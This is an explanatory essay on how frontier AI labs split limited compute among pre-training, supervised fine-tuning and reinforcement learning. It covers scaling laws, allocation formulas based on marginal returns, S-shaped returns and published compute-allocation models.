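# How frontier AI labs divide compute among training methods with diminishing returns

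## What the training stages are and what compute each one uses

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. They begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of text and code. Everything afterwards is post-training, mainly supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and learns from the results. These stages use the same chips, and each improves the model less per unit of computation as a developer puts more into it. A company with limited chips therefore has to choose how much computation each stage gets.

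### Compute and its supply

Compute is the amount of calculation a task uses. Researchers count it in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations such as a multiplication or an addition. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. Training reaches only part of that speed, and the cost appendix of *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes 40%. At that rate, one chip running for one hour (a GPU-hour) performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and costs about $1.50 to rent.

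In business, "compute" also means the specialised chips, data centres and power that a lab needs to train models and run them for customers. Compute in this sense is the biggest expense of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

The supply of compute grows fast over years but hardly changes over a few months. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) puts the company's spending at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Data centres take years to build, and sellers of computing power now require multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% of the price upfront. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, some of the capacity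 that builders announce arrives late or never.

Anthropic normally buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and demand still exceeds what it holds, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Labs sometimes find a large block of chips faster. Anthropic was negotiating with Elon Musk's companies in late March 2026 and by May had leased more than 300 megawatts of capacity from SpaceX. Still, when a lab plans a model, it mostly treats its total compute as fixed and decides only how to use it.

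### Pre-training

Pre-training uses text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, calculates which direction to move each parameter to improve the prediction, and moves each one slightly in that direction.

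Training uses about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, roughly 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs about 6ND FLOPs. A small model with 4 billion parameters trained on 320 billion tokens needs about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 17,000 hours on one A100. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* estimates that such a run costs about $26,000.

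Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal and can continue almost any text plausibly but has not yet been trained to answer questions or finish tasks. Many developers extend this stage with selected material, such as mathematics, or with longer documents. These extensions use the same computation, so *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, counts them as pre-training.

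### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on good answers to a set of prompts, so that it answers in the form its developers want. The process is much like training on web text and uses about the same compute per token, but on far fewer tokens. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 small models from scratch to study how the stages affect one another. A typical model was pre-trained on 160 billion tokens of general text and then fine-tuned on 100,000 solved mathematics problems. Some developers add preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

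A fine-tuning run uses little compute, but producing its examples may take a lot. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used for the Olmo 3 models, reports that models used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to write and filter material for the post-training stages. The flagship's schedule of 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips comes to about 1.4 million GPU-hours. That cluster used faster chips, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but data generation clearly used a substantial amount of compute.

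### Reinforcement learning

RL uses tasks without worked answers and a way to score attempts. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe it as a loop. The model generates several complete attempts, called rollouts, for each task in a batch, and a checker gives each rollout a reward. The training software then updates the model to make the better attempts more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch of rollouts. The trained model succeeds more often at the kinds of tasks it practised.

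Each part of the loop uses compute. If a batch has 100 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task and 1,000 tokens per rollout, the model must generate 1.6 million tokens before the update. Generating each token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more, as in pre-training, so the update uses about three times as many FLOPs as generation.

In reinforcement learning, most of the time in a training step usually goes to writing rollouts, the answers the model trains on. Chips run far below their top speed during this work because the model produces one token at a time and spends most of each token's time fetching stored data from memory, as the chip designer Reiner Pope explained in a 2026 lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Rollouts also differ in length, so chips that finish early wait for the slowest. Gholipour and colleagues collected measurements in which rollouts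 took between 49% and over 90% of a training step's time, with a larger share for longer answers.

The compute needed to check a model's answers depends on the task. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that adapted existing models to Cantonese, simple reward checks took 0.003 hours over 150 training steps. Running a program's tests or having another model judge an essay takes much more compute.

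A lab may run this loop several times for one product. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, from the same base model, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RL. The lab then trained a single model to imitate all the experts.

The division of compute between stages depends on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or FLOPs, because chips run at different speeds in different stages. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on another open model, puts pre-training at about 235,000 GPU-hours and post-training at about 4,000, or 1.7% as many. In FLOPs, post-training came to about 0.65% of pre-training.

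### Pre-training loss, scaling laws and diminishing returns

Developers usually measure progress in pre-training by the pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting text held out of its training data. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 5% would have a loss of 3.0, and one that always gave it 13.5% would have a loss of 2.0. Some papers call this quantity log-perplexity. The loss can never reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

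A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how the loss falls as a developer spends more. The basic form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is the floor that no amount of compute can breach, A is a constant that sets the scale, and α says how fast the loss approaches the floor. For language models α is small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives an idea of how small, using the similar law for model size: twice as many parameters lower the loss by about 5%, and halving it takes about 10,000 times as many. Such laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, so a lab can fit one to cheap small runs and forecast an expensive large one. The forecasts deserve some caution. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a survey of the literature found published estimates hard to reproduce,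 and those that rest on small models unreliable.

Suppose that the floor is 2.0, A is 1 and α is 0.1. These are round numbers for illustration. The formula then gives:

| Compute (units) | Loss | Fall in loss from the row above | Fall per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | | |
| 10 | 2.794 | 0.206 | 0.0229 |
| 100 | 2.631 | 0.163 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 2.501 | 0.130 | 0.00014 |

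The loss keeps falling, but each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by a little less than the one before and uses ten times as much compute. The last column shows the marginal return, which is the gain from one more unit of compute, averaged over each step. Diminishing returns means that this number falls, here by a factor of about 12.6 from row to row.

Returns diminish in test scores as well as in the loss. When Qi and colleagues increased the pre-training text of a 1-billion-parameter model from 20 billion to 80 billion tokens, its average accuracy on a set of common benchmarks rose from about 46% to 52%. The next 80 billion tokens added less than one percentage point. They also found that in RL, most measures of accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 16 passes over the same 100,000 problems.

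Those two curves use different units. Pre-training lowers the error in predicting text, and RL raises the success rate on chosen tasks. Comparing the marginal returns of the two stages requires a common measure of capability.

### The 2022 rule for model size and data

Labs also have to decide how to use compute within pre-training. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a lab with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a lab with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built ever larger models, training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

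Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final losses with a formula that separates the two shortages:

L(N, D) = L∞ + p/N^m + q/D^n

The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little text; p, q, m and n are fitted constants. With compute held fixed, a model 1% larger must be trained on about 1% less text, so the size penalty shrinks and the text penalty grows. The best split is where these two changes cancel, when m × p/N^m equals n × q/D^n. This is one case of the general condition that marginal returns be equal. If a lab always uses the best split, the loss depends only on compute and follows the one-line scaling law above, with α equal to mn/(m + n). If m and n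 were both 0.2, α would be 0.1, as in the table.

The fitted values of m and n were close, so model size and the amount of training text should grow at nearly the same rate. Two other analyses of the runs led to the same conclusion. Under this rule, a lab with ten times the compute would make the model and the text each about 3.2 times larger. For the largest models of the time, the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

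Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with the 2020 rule to a difference in method. The earlier team had used one fixed training schedule for all its models and treated losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. A run stopped in the middle of a long schedule does worse than a run of the same length with a schedule set for that length. The earlier method therefore made short training look less effective than it was and distorted the estimate of how much text to use with a larger compute budget.

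"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" directly tested its rule for dividing compute between model size and training data by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly in MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and scored higher in 51 of the subjects. This was the first compute-optimal rule for language models supported by a full-scale test, though the test compared only two large models.

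The rule minimizes only pre-training loss for a given training budget. A smaller model also takes less compute to run, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers have since deliberately trained some models far past 20 tokens per parameter to get that saving. RL adds another reason to train smaller models on more tokens, since each rollout token uses compute in proportion to the model's size. A section of Pope's lecture suggests that, because of RL, models may now be 100 times past the 2022 optimum.

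Qi and colleagues spent the same pre-training compute on two models, one with 4 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter and one with 1 billion parameters trained on 320. After fine-tuning and RL, the smaller model solved 20.1% of the mathematics problems and the larger one 15.7%. Both models were tiny by frontier standards, but the result shows that the base model with the lowest loss is not always the best one to start post-training from.

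### What else competes for the chips

The stages described above make up the final training run, which produces the finished model. Labs run experiments beforehand to find out what works, and these use most of the research compute at the labs Epoch AI has studied. Labs also need compute to serve the model to users, including test-time compute, which the model uses while it works on a question. Anthropic's share prospectus describes compute as one shared resource for all these purposes. Downing reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent an estimated $2.38 billion on compute for serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use.

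These uses share one pool, so giving one team more compute leaves less for the others. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI, according to a Hindustan Times article on the hunt for computing power.

Within the final run, the main question is how to split compute between pre-training and RL. The RL share is RL compute as a fraction of pre-training and RL compute combined, excluding experiments. Public figures for smaller developers vary widely. The Olmo 3 team spent about 47 days on pre-training and 9 on all of post-training, then continued its best RL run for 21 more days on 224 chips, which added about 8% to the GPU-hours of the original schedule. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, the main RL stage took 1,697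 GPU-hours and all the other added training took 327, but that project started from models others had pre-trained. A frontier lab runs both stages itself, so using more GPU-hours for RL leaves fewer for pre-training a better base model.

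## How to divide a fixed budget between two training methods

Suppose that a lab can express how good a finished model is as a single number, the model's capability. The lab has C units of compute for the final training run and spends P of them on pre-training and R on RL. A simple formula that gives both methods diminishing returns is

capability = a ln P + b ln R, with P + R = C

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are positive constants that set how strongly capability responds to each method. Doubling pre-training compute adds about 0.69a points, whether P rises from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000, so each equal gain takes twice as much additional compute as the last. Researchers have to estimate a and b from training runs. The examples below use the illustrative values a = 2 and b = 1.

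The estimates depend on the score a lab chooses. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) points out that many studies count a question as solved if any one of perhaps 100 answers is correct, although a user receives only one answer. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve chess puzzles. RL kept raising the share of puzzles solved in a single attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. So b is substantial for a lab that cares about single answers and close to zero for one that can check 16 answers and keep the best.

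### The condition for the best split

The next unit of pre-training compute adds about a/P to capability, and the next unit of RL compute adds about b/R. These are the marginal returns. If b/R is larger than a/P, the lab gains by moving a unit from pre-training to RL. Each such move lowers b/R, because R has grown, and raises a/P, because P has shrunk. The lab should keep moving compute until the two are equal:

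a/P = b/R

This means that P/R = a/b. Since P and R add up to C, the best amounts are

P = C × a/(a + b) and R = C × b/(a + b)

The shares don't depend on the total budget C. With a = 2 and b = 1, a lab should always spend two thirds of its compute on pre-training and one third on RL. Each method's marginal return keeps falling as it gets more compute, so only one split makes the two marginal returns equal, and no other split does better.

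The best split depends only on the ratio of a to b. Doubling both constants would not change it, and neither would switching to any other score that always rises when this one rises.

The shares also stay the same when one method becomes more efficient. If the same chips can generate twice as many rollouts, that adds b × 0.69 points at every level of RL spending, so the gain from spending one more unit doesn't change. The lab keeps its spending shares and gets twice as many rollouts. For the same reason, the shares apply to whatever resource is scarce. If a lab has a fixed number of GPU-hours, the best RL share of GPU-hours is b/(a + b). The RL share of FLOPs will be lower, because chips do less arithmetic per hour while generating rollouts.

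A lab needs little extra compute to make up for a moderate error in the split. The table shows how much it would need if a = 2 and b = 1.

| RL share | Extra compute needed to match the best split |
|---|---|
| 1% | 147% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 33% (best) | 0% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 67% |

A lab that wrongly assumed a and b were equal would split its compute evenly and lose the equivalent of 6% of its budget. A lab can therefore use rough estimates of a and b, as long as it avoids a very lopsided split.

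### A lab that starts with almost no RL

Labs began with such a split. Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, estimates that RL for the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought total training compute to roughly 1.01 times the pre-training compute, or P = 100 and R = 1 in the formula.

At that point one more unit of pre-training adds 2/100, or 0.02 points, and one more unit of RL adds 1/1, or 1 point. RL's marginal return is 50 times higher, so the lab should put all its new compute into RL until the marginal returns are equal, at P = 100 and R = 50. This phase takes 49 units and adds ln 50, or 3.91 points. After that both methods should grow together, with two units of pre-training for each unit of RL. Doubling the budget from 150 to 300 units then adds 3 ln 2, or 2.08 points. The first phase yields almost six times as many points per unit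 of compute as this doubling.

Most of the gain in the first phase comes from correcting the split. If the lab could redivide its original 101 units, with 67 for pre-training and 34 for RL, it would gain 2.7 points without new compute. The growth from 101 to 150 units accounts for the other 1.2 points. A lab can make this correction only once, so extrapolating from the years in which labs made it will overestimate future progress.

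Ord describes the same change in terms of total training compute. In his illustration, OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, which raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that the period when RL could bring gains with little added total compute is nearly over.

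That conclusion is sound, but the 5.5-fold increase in total compute comes from scaling RL alone. Starting from 100 units of each method, 900 more units of RL add 2.30 points in the formula. Dividing the same 1,100 units optimally between the two methods would add 5.28 points. This split helps only if more pre-training is still worthwhile, and Ord holds that the growth of pre-training has stalled.

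### Returns that fade at different speeds

Under the logarithmic formula, the marginal return to each method is inversely proportional to the compute C already spent on it. Real returns may fall faster or slower. For example, under the scaling law for pre-training loss with α = 0.1, the gain from one more unit of compute falls as 1/C^1.1, slightly faster than 1/C.

Suppose the marginal return to pre-training still falls as 1/P, but the marginal return to RL falls as 1/R^y. The marginal returns then stay equal only if R grows in proportion to P^(1/y). If y is less than 1, the returns to RL fall more slowly than the returns to pre-training, so R should grow faster than P. Each case in the table starts from the same best split, with P = 100 and R = 50.

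| Pre-training compute | RL share if y = 0.8 | RL share if y = 1 | RL share if y = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 33% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 33% | 17% |

With a large enough budget, the method whose returns fade more slowly takes nearly all the compute. The change is gradual, though. Pre-training compute has to grow a hundredfold for the RL share to rise from a third to about three fifths, or fall to about a sixth, depending on which method that is. A commenter on Ord's essay made the same argument and added that the ratio matters only at the budgets labs will reach in the near future, which they put at 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOPs. The commenter also predicted that neither method would ever fall to a tiny share, because RL can teach skills that a model can't learn from ordinary text.

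### Substitutes and complements

Two methods are substitutes if more of one lowers the marginal return to the other, and complements if more of one raises it. In the basic formula they are neither, since the marginal return to RL, b/R, does not depend on P.

Two training methods are perfect substitutes if they teach a model exactly the same things. If one unit of RL always improved a model as much as three units of pre-training, capability would depend only on P + 3R, where P and R are the units of pre-training and RL. At equal prices per unit, the lab should spend everything on RL. If the price of pre-training fell to less than a third of the price of RL, the lab should spend the whole budget on pre-training instead.

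Pre-training and RL are more likely to be complements, because RL strengthens whatever produced successful attempts, and a weak base model produces few successes. To add this to the example, let b equal ln P/ln 100. b is still 1 when P = 100 but only 0.5 when P = 10, so the weaker base model halves the value of RL.

Pre-training now raises capability directly and also makes the lab's RL more productive, so its marginal return becomes (2 + ln R/ln 100)/P. A lab at P = 100 and R = 1 should still begin by adding only RL, but only until R reaches 36 instead of 50. The best RL share also rises with the budget, from 19% when P = 10 to 26% when P = 100, 31% when P = 1,000 and 34% when P = 10,000. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their chess models, where the best RL share for the smallest model rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

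*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a similar effect for a developer who divides a fixed budget between training examples and repeated attempts at each question at test time. Up to a point, more training makes each additional attempt more useful. While that holds, the developer should train more than it would if it assumed a fixed value per attempt.

### S-shaped returns

The argument for equal marginal returns assumes curves that flatten from the start, and RL's curve may not. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) studied a learning system simple enough to describe with equations. In its RL stage, the system makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and receives a reward only if all of them are correct. With six decisions, a system that guesses earns a reward in 1.6% of its attempts, and one that gets each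 decision right 90% of the time earns a reward in 53%. Learning is therefore slow at first, speeds up as rewards become common, and slows again near the limit. They saw a similar plateau when they trained Olmo 2 1B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. Without supervised fine-tuning beforehand, its reward stayed near zero early in RL.

Equal marginal returns do not guarantee the best split when a method's curve is S-shaped, meaning that it steepens and then flattens. Suppose the RL term in the example is 4R²/(R² + 400) instead of ln R. It yields almost nothing at first, is steepest at about R = 12, and approaches 4 points at large R. At P = 100 and R = 1, both methods have a marginal return of 0.020, and capability is 9.22. Spending 61 units on pre-training and 40 on RL would give 11.42. Even spending all 101 units on pre-training would be slightly better than the split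 of 100 and 1, at 9.23.

A lab in this position could easily find in a small trial that RL was no better than pre-training at the margin and wrongly leave the split alone, when 40 times as much RL would have helped a great deal. To avoid this, it needs at least one run large enough to get past the plateau.

Srivastava and Bullo, in *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, analysed this kind of problem for a human operator who divides time among surveillance feeds. They showed that, when returns are S-shaped, the best plan gives each option either nothing or more than some critical amount. Likewise, in the training example, the lab should spend nothing on RL if its total budget is 29 units or less, but about 14 units if its budget is 30.

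When returns are S-shaped, it can also be best to fund only one of two equally good options. Suppose a lab is considering RL programmes for coding and biology, each of which would add 4x²/(x² + 400) points for x units of compute. With 25 units, an even split adds 2.25 points and any small shift makes the result worse, but spending all 25 units on one programme adds 2.44 points. With 40 units, the even split is better, adding 4.0 points against 3.2. Srivastava and Bullo's rule for any number of identical options is to calculate the total return from dividing the budget equally among one option, two options and so on, and choose the number with the highest total.

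The calculation gets harder when there are many dissimilar options. Udell and Boyd (2014) proved in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also found that it's usually manageable with only a few constraints, such as a single budget. For two or three training stages, a lab can compare many possible splits. The difficulty is more likely to arise inside RL, where hundreds of task types may compete for compute.

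A method may also saturate completely, for example because a lab has run out of useful text or tasks. The lab should then hold that method at its limit and put all further compute into the other one, whatever the ratio of a to b.

### One base model for several releases

Labs often build more than one product from a base model. For example, OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to its existing model GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes trained model weights as non-rival, meaning that any number of users can share them without using them up. Similarly, any number of products can share a base model.

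Suppose that a lab uses one base model for n releases, gives each release its own RL run of R units, and wants the highest total capability across all of them. The budget is now P + nR = C. One more unit of pre-training adds a/P to every release, or n × a/P in total, and one more unit of RL adds b/R to a single release. Equal marginal returns require

P/R = n × a/b

The ratio of pre-training to RL for each release is therefore n times as high as for a model that the lab uses for only one release. With 300 units and one release, the lab should spend 200 on pre-training and 100 on RL. With four releases, it should still spend 200 on pre-training, but 25 on RL for each release. RL takes a third of the total in both cases. An outsider looking at just one of the four releases would calculate an RL share of 11% (25 of 225 units), and might wrongly infer that the lab considered RL unimportant.

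This calculation assumes that every release starts from the base model. If each release instead continues from the previous one, the RL accumulates, and the fourth release benefits from up to 100 units.

Emadi notes that shared pre-training compute can count as already spent when a team makes one deployment decision, but should be included when someone compares two technologies from start to finish. He recommends reporting both figures separately. A lab planning its next release can use its existing base model without more pre-training, but a better base model may require a complete new pre-training run.

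That makes the choice less smooth than the basic formula implies. Suppose a lab has trained a model with P = 100 and R = 50 and must start again from zero if it wants a better base model. If it receives 150 new units of compute, starting over with the best split would only reproduce the model it already has, while continuing RL on the old base model would add ln 4, or 1.39 points. A new base model is better only once the lab has about 280 new units, nearly twice the compute it used for the first model. On these assumptions, a lab should extend RL on an old base model for some time and then spend a large amount of compute on a new one.

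*GATE* leaves this feature out. Epoch AI adds training compute smoothly to the largest run, on the grounds that budgets grow so fast that the latest addition makes up most of the total. This is reasonable for forecasts over many years, but it obscures the choice a lab faces between one release and the next.

### When a third method appears

The basic formula extends to a new method. Suppose a lab has reached P = 100 and R = 50 when researchers invent a third training method, which adds c ln X points for X units of compute, with c = 1. The lab starts with X = 1. The best shares of the total budget are now a/(a + b + c) for pre-training, b/(a + b + c) for RL and c/(a + b + c) for the new method. With these numbers, the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter.

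One more unit of the new method adds 1 point, against 0.02 for pre-training or RL. RL offered the same advantage earlier. The lab should therefore put all new compute into the new method until X = 50, which takes 49 units and adds 3.91 points. Pre-training's share of the total falls from two thirds to half, and RL's from a third to a quarter, but neither loses any compute as long as the budget is growing. If the budget were fixed at 151 units, the lab should move about a quarter of each older method's compute to the new one, and it would still gain 2.8 points.

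A new method can thus keep progress fast even while returns to every existing method are falling. The size of the effect depends on c. A method with a small c also has a high marginal return when nobody has spent much on it, but the lab reaches the best share sooner and gains less on the way.

Patel and colleagues model how pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and RL affect one another. They searched numerically for the best way to divide budgets of different sizes among the three methods, and found that the best shares change with the budget. Pre-training took the largest share. When 20% of the labels in the fine-tuning examples were wrong, the share for RL first rose and then fell as the budget grew. In this model, more supervised fine-tuning shortens the plateau at the start of RL and improves the accuracy that RL eventually reaches.

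The best division also depended on label quality. With perfect labels, supervised fine-tuning used compute more efficiently than RL after pre-training. RL's share grew as the labels became noisier, because the reward signal in the model is always correct. When the researchers left out one method at a time, with 30% of labels wrong, pre-training plus supervised fine-tuning performed best at small budgets and pre-training plus RL performed best at larger ones. Using all three methods was best wherever compute limited performance.

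These results come from networks with a single layer, which stays frozen after pre-training. The calculation also leaves out the cost of obtaining good examples, which can be high. The exact shares are therefore of little use to a lab. The results are still useful because they show that the best RL share can rise and later fall as a budget grows, even with fixed tasks and methods. A lab whose best RL share has risen for several generations can't assume it will keep rising.

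### Published models of compute allocation

Economic models of AI more often divide compute between training a model and running it than between pre-training and RL. Some use nearly the same mathematics as the formula above.

The closest result is in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. It starts from evidence that a developer can spend about ten times more compute on training and about ten times less on inference (running the finished model), or the reverse, without changing performance. More generally, if multiplying training compute by 10^β makes up for dividing inference compute by 10^α, then a developer reaches a given performance with the least total compute by spending a share α/(α + β) on training and β/(α + β) on inference. These shares match the formula, with α in place of a and β in place of b.

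The post checks the result with α = 2, β = 1 and a budget of 300 zettaFLOPs, where one zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations. The developer should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. If it started with 150 for each, it could raise training by 26%, cut inference by 37% and get the same performance with a total of about 283. The same percentage changes from 200 and 100 would raise the total to about 315. The post minimizes the compute needed for a given performance, whereas a lab with a fixed budget maximizes performance, but both problems lead to the same split.

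Epoch AI conclude that spending on training and inference should be of similar size, since with β = 1, one could be more than ten times the other only if α were above 10 or below 0.1. They think the most plausible way for this to be wrong is that developers exhaust the known trade-offs. The result requires the exchange rate to be constant only near the split the developer chooses. Similarly, a lab dividing compute between pre-training and RL needs to know the ratio of a to b only near its current split, and can estimate it again after each large change.

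The *GATE* model from Epoch AI builds a similar exchange rate into a simulation of the whole economy. It counts compute in effective FLOPs, which adjust for improvements in software. A system's capability depends on

training compute × ι^(1/m)

where ι is the factor by which the system increases its compute on a task at run time, and m is between 1 and 2. If a developer trains with 10³⁰ FLOPs and m is 2, using 100 times more compute on a task has the same effect as training with 10³¹ FLOPs. The logarithm of this expression is ln(training compute) + (1/m) ln ι, so it has the same form as the formula for pre-training and RL, with weights of 1 and 1/m. *GATE* also sets a maximum for ι, because known techniques can exchange only a few factors of ten between training and inference.

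*GATE* and the basic formula both treat compute as interchangeable between uses and assume that each tenfold increase adds the same value, at least within limits. Their objectives differ, however. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses investment over many years to maximize household consumption and pays for run-time compute on every task, whereas a lab pays for an RL run once. *GATE* also combines pre-training, RL and other stages into one total, so it can predict how much compute goes to training but not what share goes to RL.

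*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the 2022 formula for model size and training text by adding a penalty that falls as a model makes more attempts at each question. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOPs per token, so a fixed amount of compute C_inf for each token of the final answer allows about C_inf/2N attempts, and a smaller model can make more of them. The best model under this calculation, which leaves out RL, is therefore smaller and trained on more text than the 2022 rule recommends for pre-training alone.

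All these models take the relationship between compute and performance as given, usually from experiments with one training recipe. Emadi distinguishes the performance of a tested procedure from the best performance possible with the same resources. If a lab's results get worse when it adds RL, that result describes its own RL method and tasks, and a different method might still make good use of the compute. The constants a and b also depend on the recipe. If a lab improves its RL method, b can rise, which moves the best split toward RL even if the budget stays the same.

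## What extra compute buys in pre-training and in reinforcement learning

The best split between pre-training and RL depends on the constants a and b. Researchers estimate each constant by scaling up one method while holding the other fixed, then fitting a curve to the results. They have fitted such curves to pre-training since 2020. The first large public study of RL came out in late 2025, and later results conflict with it on whether the gains level off or continue for thousands of training steps.

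### Pre-training

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has claimed that pre-training has stalled. In the discussion of his essays, he separated three questions behind that claim: whether the loss still falls with compute as the scaling laws predict, how fast labs are adding compute, and how much each tenfold increase in compute helps in practice.

Ord thinks the scaling laws may well still hold, and labs still plan with them. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's 2026 report on its first in-house reasoning model, describes how the team fitted the standard law to models of increasing size and used it to measure the gains from design changes. The team used the fitted curve to estimate how much compute the old design would have needed to match a new design's loss. After several rounds of redesign, the old design would have needed about 1.7 times as much compute as the new one. Ord's claim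 is only about adding chips, so it excludes such gains.

A scaling law describes one mixture of training data and one kind of test text, so comparing mixtures in small runs can give the wrong ranking for larger ones. Microsoft AI compared a mixture rich in science and mathematics with one that was about half code. In small models, the science mixture gave a lower loss on scientific text. In models that used 23 billion parameters per token and trained on about 20 trillion tokens, the code mixture overtook it midway through training. The team suspects the cause was two repetitive sources, which made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the other. These sources helped the small models, but the larger ones had little left to learn from them.

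Ord estimates that compute for frontier models grew more than tenfold a year before GPT-4 and has grown less than threefold a year since. A commenter on his work estimates that training compute grew twelvefold every two years from 2022 to 2026, or about 3.5-fold a year, which is close to Ord's post-GPT-4 figure.

Commenters disagree about how much progress each tenfold increase in compute produces. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, was disappointed with the result and soon withdrew the model. Ord concludes that a tenfold increase now produces less progress than it did, possibly because labs had already used all the books and had only poorer text to add. Another commenter, citing the writer Vladimir Nesov, replied that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took a hundredfold increase. If returns are logarithmic, a tenfold increase should produce about half as much progress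 as that step did. The chips for another hundredfold increase will arrive only between 2028 and 2030.

Ord's own figures fit this reply. With logarithmic returns, a lab that triples its compute each year gains 48% as much as one that increases it tenfold each year. Ord estimates that pre-training now contributes roughly half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4. Slower growth in compute would explain that drop even if each tenfold increase still brought the same gain.

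A shortage of text could still reduce the gains from future increases in pre-training compute. One commenter expects natural text to run out at about 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOPs. Microsoft AI's base model uses about 35 billion parameters per token, so by the 6ND rule its main run of 30 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The company had 29 trillion distinct tokens to draw on. The model saw the mathematical text about five times on average and the code about twice, but only half of the general web text, so text on the subjects a lab cares most about runs short first. A run of 10²⁷ FLOPs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters would need about 380 trillion tokens.

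### The sigmoid law for RL

RL raises a success rate, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted it with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, the success rate after C units of RL compute is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

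The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems whose answers software can check. In the standard set-up, each update used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each. After every 100 updates, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training, again with 16 rollouts each.

Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and the later results closely matched its predictions. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645 and a steepness B of 1.70. The table shows what this steepness implies.

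| RL compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the total gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 9% | |
| 1/2 | 24% | 15 points |
| 1 | 50% | 26 points |
| 2 | 76% | 26 points |
| 4 | 91% | 15 points |
| 8 | 97% | 6 points |

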